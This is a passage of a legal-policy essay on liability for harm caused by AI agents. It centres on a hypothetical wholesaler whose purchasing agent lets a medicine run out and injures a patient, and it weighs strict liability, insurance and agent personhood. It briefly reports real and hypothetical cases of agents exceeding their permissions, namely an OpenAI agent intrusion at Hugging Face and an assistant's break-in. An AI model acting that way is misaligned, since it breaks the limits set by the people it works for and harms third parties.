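Most of these laws would not apply to D. Its agent used its own credentials and sent cancellations that suppliers accepted, so there is no apparent hacking offence. D deceived nobody. Purchasing for a medicine wholesaler is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so S would not have to report P's injury under the Act. The Californian and New York laws apply to developers like M, and the GDPR has little bearing on stock orders.

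The law most likely to apply to D is medicines law. D needs an authorisation to trade, and a regulator can enforce the duty to maintain supplies that P would cite in a negligence claim. Under EU guidelines on distributing medicines, wholesalers should also show that a computer system works reliably before they use it, and let only authorised people enter or change its data. An inspector could ask D how it validated the agent and who approved a minimum of zero. If the answers were bad enough, the regulator could suspend D's authorisation, which would probably hurt D more than a fine.

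A regulator could have asked the same questions before P was injured, but P and P's lawyers could not, because P had no reason to know the agent existed.

### Acting before harm or producing paperwork

The main argument for regulating agents in advance is that private claims come too late for the injured person, and may never come at all if the losses are small and spread among thousands of people. A regulator can also learn from incidents that hurt nobody. For example, OpenAI's losses of control would have been useful to know about even if none had led to an attack.

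Critics reply that duties written for fixed systems will mostly produce paperwork. A provider can accurately describe an agent's purpose, tools and expected behaviour when it goes on sale, but much of that description may be wrong a month later. An approval step can satisfy a requirement for human oversight even if the approver clicks "yes" to everything. D could have filed a full description of its agent, its spending limit and its minimum-stock list, and still run out of the medicine. California alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, so a requirement to write such policies might not have prevented the intrusion.

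The objection is strong against duties to describe a system but much weaker against duties to check something, and the AI Act contains both. If D's agent had counted as high-risk, D would have had to make sure that its input data suited the purpose, which could have led someone to compare the minimums with sales. But D could also have met that duty by writing a sentence in a file, unless an inspector was likely to ask for the results of the check.

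Regulators would do better to ask for evidence that changes with the agent, such as when the stop switch was last tested, which orders were blocked and which incidents the agent caused. The monthly check of minimums in D's control register is evidence of this kind, and it would remain useful however often S replaced the model. Reporting duties have the same advantage, because they apply to events and don't depend on an accurate description of the system. They would be more useful if they covered near misses, though a regulator that asks for every minor error will receive more reports than it can read.

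## Deciding who pays when everyone took reasonable care

Negligence requires carelessness, and product liability requires a defect. If every firm was careful and nobody can show a defect, a person injured by an agent may have no claim against anyone.

In a variation of the wholesaler's case, everyone takes reasonable care. D compares its minimums with sales, S tests the agent on lists that contain mistakes, and M tells S about the model's known faults. One week the agent discusses delivery dates with two suppliers' agents, and both suppliers postpone delivery because of an interaction that no test had revealed. The medicine runs out. C again spends €180,000 on emergency supply, and P suffers the same €820,000 injury.

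Blameless cases are probably rarer than they first seem, because P's lawyers would look for a check that somebody should have made, and with hindsight they would often find one. But IMDA's working group accepted that even the break-in by Alice's assistant could have happened with every firm taking reasonable care. Stanciuc reports a similar warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and current law might make nobody liable.

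There are several ways to deal with the €1,000,000 loss.

| Answer | Who pays | What it encourages | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the loss where it falls | C and P | Clinics and patients buy their own insurance | Firms can ignore the remaining risk |
| Strict liability on the deployer | D | D uses the agent only where it is worth the risk | D cannot change the model and may be unable to pay |
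| Strict liability on the system provider | S | S tests more and limits what the agent can do | S knows little about each customer's business |
| Strict liability on the model developer | M | M looks for safer ways to train models | M cannot see how customers use the model |
| Presumption against whoever built the coordinating agent | S, unless it rebuts the presumption | S chooses partners carefully and keeps logs | Proof of care may be enough to rebut it |
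| Shared liability, with one firm paying first | D at first, then M and S contribute | Firms check one another's safeguards and finances | The firm that pays first may never recover the rest |
| Compulsory insurance or a fund | Insurers, or every firm that pays a levy | Care, if riskier firms pay more | A flat charge does not reward care |
| Legal personality for the agent | The agent, from its own assets | Owners leave the agent with few assets | There may be nothing to collect |

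### Care and the amount of activity

Negligence law gives a firm a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. A firm that has taken them pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it can ignore those accidents when deciding how much to use an agent. Under strict liability, it pays for them too. This difference, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1980, is the main economic argument for strict liability in blameless cases, where using the agent less would have helped but more care would not.

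Suppose that letting the agent manage one more medicine saves D €300 a year. Even with reasonable care, it adds a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of a €1,000,000 loss, so the expected harm is €500 a year. Under negligence, D keeps the €300 and other people bear the risk. Under strict liability, D would expect to lose €200 a year, so it would leave this medicine to a human buyer. If another medicine carried the same risk but the agent saved €2,000 a year on it, D would still use the agent under strict liability, because the saving would exceed the expected harm.

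Nobody can measure a 1 in 2,000 chance like this one today. One advantage of strict liability is that a court does not have to estimate the risk. D has to make its own estimate and pays if that estimate is too optimistic.

Strict liability gives victims no similar reason to limit their own activities. This can be a drawback when victims contribute to the risk, but P cannot reasonably take less medicine than P needs.

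The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed another principle, that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. In the original case, S could have added a comparison with sales for €40,000 a year, or €2,000 for each of its 20 customers, while D's own check would have cost €5,000. In the blameless case, nobody knows of a cheap precaution, so it makes more sense to ask who is most likely to find one. A strictly liable firm gains from discovering safety measures that no court would yet expect, whereas under negligence such a discovery may do no more than raise the standard the firm has to meet.

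### Deployer, provider or developer

D decides whether an agent should buy medicines at all, and P can easily find D. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* argues that when an organisation lets an agent act without prior human review, legal duties should follow from that choice.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, compare people who use AI with principals, who answer for what their agents do. Some laws require proof of what a person intended or knew, partly to protect human liberty. For example, American law makes it hard for public figures to sue for defamation so that people are not afraid to criticise them. Ayres and Balkin argue that software has no such liberty to protect, and that requiring proof of intent could let its users escape liability. They would judge the agent's behaviour by an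 objective standard and hold the people and organisations behind it responsible. They also want the law to cover the decision whether to use AI, similar to Shavell's point about activity.

They argue that people should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. This principle could make blameless cases much rarer. If a human buyer had carelessly let both deliveries slip, D would be liable as the employer, however well it had trained and supervised the buyer. Applied to the agent, the same rule would make D pay if a competent buyer would not have let both deliveries slip.

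Ayres and Balkin allow for this result but do not clearly adopt it. They permit strict liability in some settings, but they translate the agent's objective standard into a duty of reasonable care for the people who design and use the agent. For false statements about people, one of their two main examples, they recommend negligence. If a court applied negligence to the wholesaler, P would still have no claim.

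An article in Lawfare favours making producers pay, because they are generally best placed to reduce a product's risks and can spread the cost through their prices. S could do both. If the expected harm from each customer's use of the agent were €500 a year, S could charge each customer €500 more a year. But a stationery wholesaler creates much less risk than D, so S would have to charge riskier customers more. Otherwise the wholesaler would help pay for D's risks, and D would have little reason to use the agent less.

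Pricing is even harder for M, whose model may write poems for one customer and buy medicines for another. Yet M has the most control over the model's basic behaviour, and the gaps in liability that Rossini described in December 2026 especially concern developers like M. The wholesaler's case suggests some reasons for these gaps: M has no contract with P, could foresee trouble only in general terms, and can argue that S chose the model for this job.

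The CLAIM Act, a draft bill from US Representative Lori Trahan, would help outsiders sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. A separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would apply to developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so it would not help P when the developer took reasonable care.

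The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make developers of the largest models strictly liable, but only for catastrophes. In summarizing the case for the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) compares developing these models to blasting, which carries a high risk even with safeguards. It also argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside developers' laboratories.

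The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, substantial injuries to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can accumulate over 12 months. P could therefore rely on the bill if M's models had substantially injured at least 499 other people within the same 12 months, but not if P was the only victim.

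The bill exempts deployers and firms like S from this liability, though not from liability under other laws. It also voids any contract term that would make them reimburse the developer. Without that rule, M could accept liability to the public and then recover the money from S or D, which might have had no way to prevent the harm.

### Borrowing from the law on animals

Like AI agents, animals act on their own and cannot pay for the harm they cause. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center want to borrow from medieval English law on animals. They would classify an AI system by how risky it is and whether a person or organisation can answer for it (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

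| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | Pomeranian: New York City's chatbot, which wrongly told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of people have modified |
| **Higher risk** | Pit bull: a system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: agents that earn money, write software and create more agents |

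Owners of both Pomeranians and pit bulls would be responsible for the harm their dogs cause, but pit bulls would need closer regulation, much as medieval people tolerated foxes but killed wolves.

The scheme is sensible for deciding which systems need the most attention, but less useful for dividing a loss. D's purchasing agent probably falls in the pit bull category, but that does not determine which of D, S and M should pay, because each controls part of the agent, whereas a dog usually has one keeper.

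Farrar's article describes OpenAI's July intrusion at Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario. The agents look more like pit bulls that got out of their owner's yard, since OpenAI had built them and was running them, and California has sued the company.

Under the common law, the keeper of a naturally dangerous animal, such as a tiger, was strictly liable for the harm it did. The keeper of a dog was strictly liable only if the keeper knew that this particular dog had a dangerous tendency, such as biting people. If courts treated agents like dogs, S would not be strictly liable for the first incident of an unfamiliar kind, so the first victim, who might be P, would get nothing. S would be strictly liable for later incidents of that kind if it kept supplying the agent unchanged. This would give S a strong reason to fix known faults, but also a reason to avoid learning about them.

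### The objections in Singapore's paper

Members of IMDA's group disagreed about strict liability. Supporters said it would compensate victims without making them trace a fault through training, design and deployment, and would encourage firms to sell agents for narrower purposes with better safeguards. Some members saw a precedent in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which the owners of a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine were liable without proof of their own negligence. Others were reluctant to treat an agent as a dangerous thing.

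Opponents of strict liability worried that firms would face open-ended claims. Harm from an agent can spread widely and unpredictably, and firms may stay out of a market if they cannot tell how much they might owe. The group considered limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer sales, capping the amount owed, or covering only people within one or two "hops" of the agent.

These limits would make liability easier to predict, but some would leave victims without full compensation. A €500,000 cap would leave C and P to bear half their loss. A one-hop limit might cover the extra costs of C, a business that buys from D, but exclude P, an injured patient further down the line. It would be better to limit strict liability to bodily injury, which is usually easier to count than financial loss and harder for the victim to absorb.

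Another concern was that users would become careless if someone else always paid. To address this, a court could reduce the compensation of users whose own carelessness contributed to the loss. Users who harm other people could also remain liable. P did not use the agent, so compensating P would not make P careless.

Some members objected that strict liability treats a firm that invested in testing just like one that did not. Others replied that the careful firm also chose to release or use something it knew to be unpredictable. A careful firm should also pay less overall under strict liability, because it pays as much for each accident but should have fewer of them. If testing reduces the yearly chance of a €1,000,000 loss from 2% to 0.5%, the firm's expected payments fall from €20,000 to €5,000. The objection is stronger if tests do little to prevent accidents, or if insurers charge every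 firm the same premium.

### Dividing the loss when one firm cannot pay

Suppose the law makes M, S and D strictly liable, and a court assigns them 20%, 30% and 50% of the responsibility. S is insolvent and pays nothing.

| | Responsibility | If each firm owes only its share | If the firms are jointly liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| M pays | 20% | €200,000 | About €286,000 |
| S pays | 30% | €0 | €0 |
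| D pays | 50% | €500,000 | About €714,000 |
| C and P lose | None | €300,000 | €0 |

If each firm owes only its own share, the victims bear S's €300,000. Dividing it in proportion to their losses would cost P €246,000 and C €54,000. Under joint liability, M and D cover it instead. Their shares are in the ratio 2 to 5, so M pays two-sevenths, or about €86,000, on top of its own €200,000, and D pays the other five-sevenths.

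Joint liability seems fairer, at least for injuries. Somebody has to bear the risk that S cannot pay, and P had no way to avoid that risk. D chose S as its supplier and M accepted S as a customer, so both could have asked whether S had insurance. Joint liability can still be hard on a rich firm with a small share of the responsibility. If D could not pay either, M would owe the full €1,000,000 despite having only a 20% share.

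IMDA's group suggested basing each firm's percentage on its control over the agent when nobody was at fault. Measuring that control could take years of technical argument, so the group also considered making one firm pay the victims first and then recover contributions from the others. The law could choose the firm that is financially strongest or closest to the harm.

If D paid first, P would not have to wait for that argument to end. D would pay €1,000,000 and recover €200,000 from M, but nothing from S. It would lose €800,000 unless the law made M share the shortfall. If S had to pay first, the scheme would fail at once.

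In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires a self-driving vehicle's insurer to compensate the victim of an accident. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible for the accident.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, also takes a firm's ability to pay into account. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that a deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. This would spare small deployers the cost of a lawsuit, but the developer may be insolvent by the time the victim wins.

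### When an agent chooses its own partners

Deciding which firms should share a loss is harder when an agent chooses its partners while it runs. Suppose S's agent hands a task to company X's agent, which calls company Y's agent, and the combination causes harm. Srinivasan points out that California's ban on blaming the AI does not settle which of the three companies should be liable. The usual rules on component makers do not settle it either, because they assume the components are fixed in advance.

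Srinivasan suggests three rules legislators could adopt: joint liability, liability in proportion to fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible. In this example, the presumption would apply to S.

The presumption would give P an obvious firm to sue. S would have a reason to restrict its agent to partners it trusted, and to record every handoff in case it needed to prove what happened. But the rule must specify what S has to prove to escape liability. If proof of reasonable care is enough, the presumption doesn't help P when no one was careless. If S must prove that another company's agent caused the harm, P may have to sue another careful company. The presumption solves the problem only if it is paired with strict liability.

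It can also point to someone who cannot pay, such as a volunteer who published the coordinating agent for free. In that case, it would make more sense to start with the deployer who connected the agent to real customers and suppliers.

### Compulsory insurance and funds

Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that the liable firm can pay, though it does not determine who is liable. Most countries require drivers to carry it for this reason. If the law had required S to hold enough cover, its insolvency would not have left a €300,000 gap.

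A duty to buy insurance works only if someone will sell it, and insurers already find losses from agents hard to price. If they refused to cover agents that purchase medicine, the duty would amount to a ban on using agents for that task. Legislators might accept a ban on the riskiest uses, but they should choose it deliberately.

A public fund could pay victims without a finding that any firm was liable. Since 1988, the US vaccine injury programme has used a tax on each dose to compensate people without requiring proof of fault. A levy on deployers could pay for a similar fund, though many losses in a single year might exhaust it.

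If every deployer pays the same levy, careful firms get no benefit from their care. The fund could charge more for riskier uses and recover its payments from firms found negligent. P would still have to show that an agent caused the harm, which may be difficult because medicine shortages have many causes. The vaccine programme reduces this problem by listing injuries and presuming that a vaccine caused them if they appear within a set time. Nobody has enough experience with agents to write a similar list.

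A fund is most useful when the victim cannot find the person running the agent, because the fund can pay without a defendant, while every form of strict liability needs one.

### Making the agent a legal person

If the law made agents legal persons, P could sue the agent itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that legal personhood does not depend on whether an AI is conscious. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an agent could be subject to penalties without having a right to vote.

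The paper's main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it later causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. The paper compares the agent to a ship, which a court can seize and sell to pay a claim when the owner is far away or hidden behind other companies. A court could similarly take an agent's money or stop its software from running.

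The comparison is weaker for agents that have owners. A ship is valuable and hard to replace, so its owner has a reason to defend it in court. If a court shuts down an agent, its owner may be able to start another copy the same day. If D's agent were a legal person with €10,000 in its account, C and P would recover 1% of their loss. D would have good reason to keep the balance that low, unless the law required a minimum amount or made D pay the rest. Under either rule, the compensation would really come from D or an insurer.

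In an article in Undark (2026), a researcher who studies AI personas warns of "responsibility laundering", in which people blame an agent for what they did through it. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), notes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but they acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. An agent may have no such person behind it. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, conclude that attributing an agent's conduct to people achieves the practical aims of legal personhood without its moral implications.

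That conclusion seems right for D's agent, because D, S and M can all be sued. Personhood might help with an agent that has no owner and has its own money, but a court could probably seize the money without treating the agent as a person.

### Leaving the matter to the courts

Most of IMDA's group thought that existing judge-made law, adapted case by case, could deal with many of the disputes. Judges can respond to actual accidents instead of predicting them, as legislators must, and a statute written for today's agents could soon be out of date. Courts have also created strict liability before, in *Rylands* and in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), where California's highest court applied it to defective products. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) gives some support to gradual change by arguing, on economic grounds, that AI disrupts liability law less than people assume.

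Courts could also find fault in more cases by taking a broader view of foreseeability. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a developer should not escape liability for an injury just because the exact way it happened was novel, complex or obscure. That would help P if S or M had been careless, but it would not create liability for a firm that had taken every reasonable precaution.

Judges would have to extend strict liability to software to cover that case, and some would refuse. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), the House of Lords held that even a claim under *Rylands* requires foreseeable damage of the relevant type, and thought Parliament was generally better placed to impose strict liability for high-risk operations. Waiting for courts may also leave early victims unpaid, and companies can settle the cases that would have clarified the law.

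Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the White House's reliance on existing law by telling Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. But existing law mostly makes creators liable only for carelessness or defects. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive has led to renewed calls for legislation in Europe.

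Legislators could leave most disputes to the courts but protect people in P's position by making deployers strictly liable for bodily injury in a short list of high-risk uses. They could also require insurance where it is available and let the deployer or its insurer recover from S and M. P would then receive €820,000 without waiting for the firms to agree on their shares, and C would rely on its contract with D. The main difficulty would be writing the list, because a purchasing agent looks like ordinary office software, and its risk depends on what it buys.
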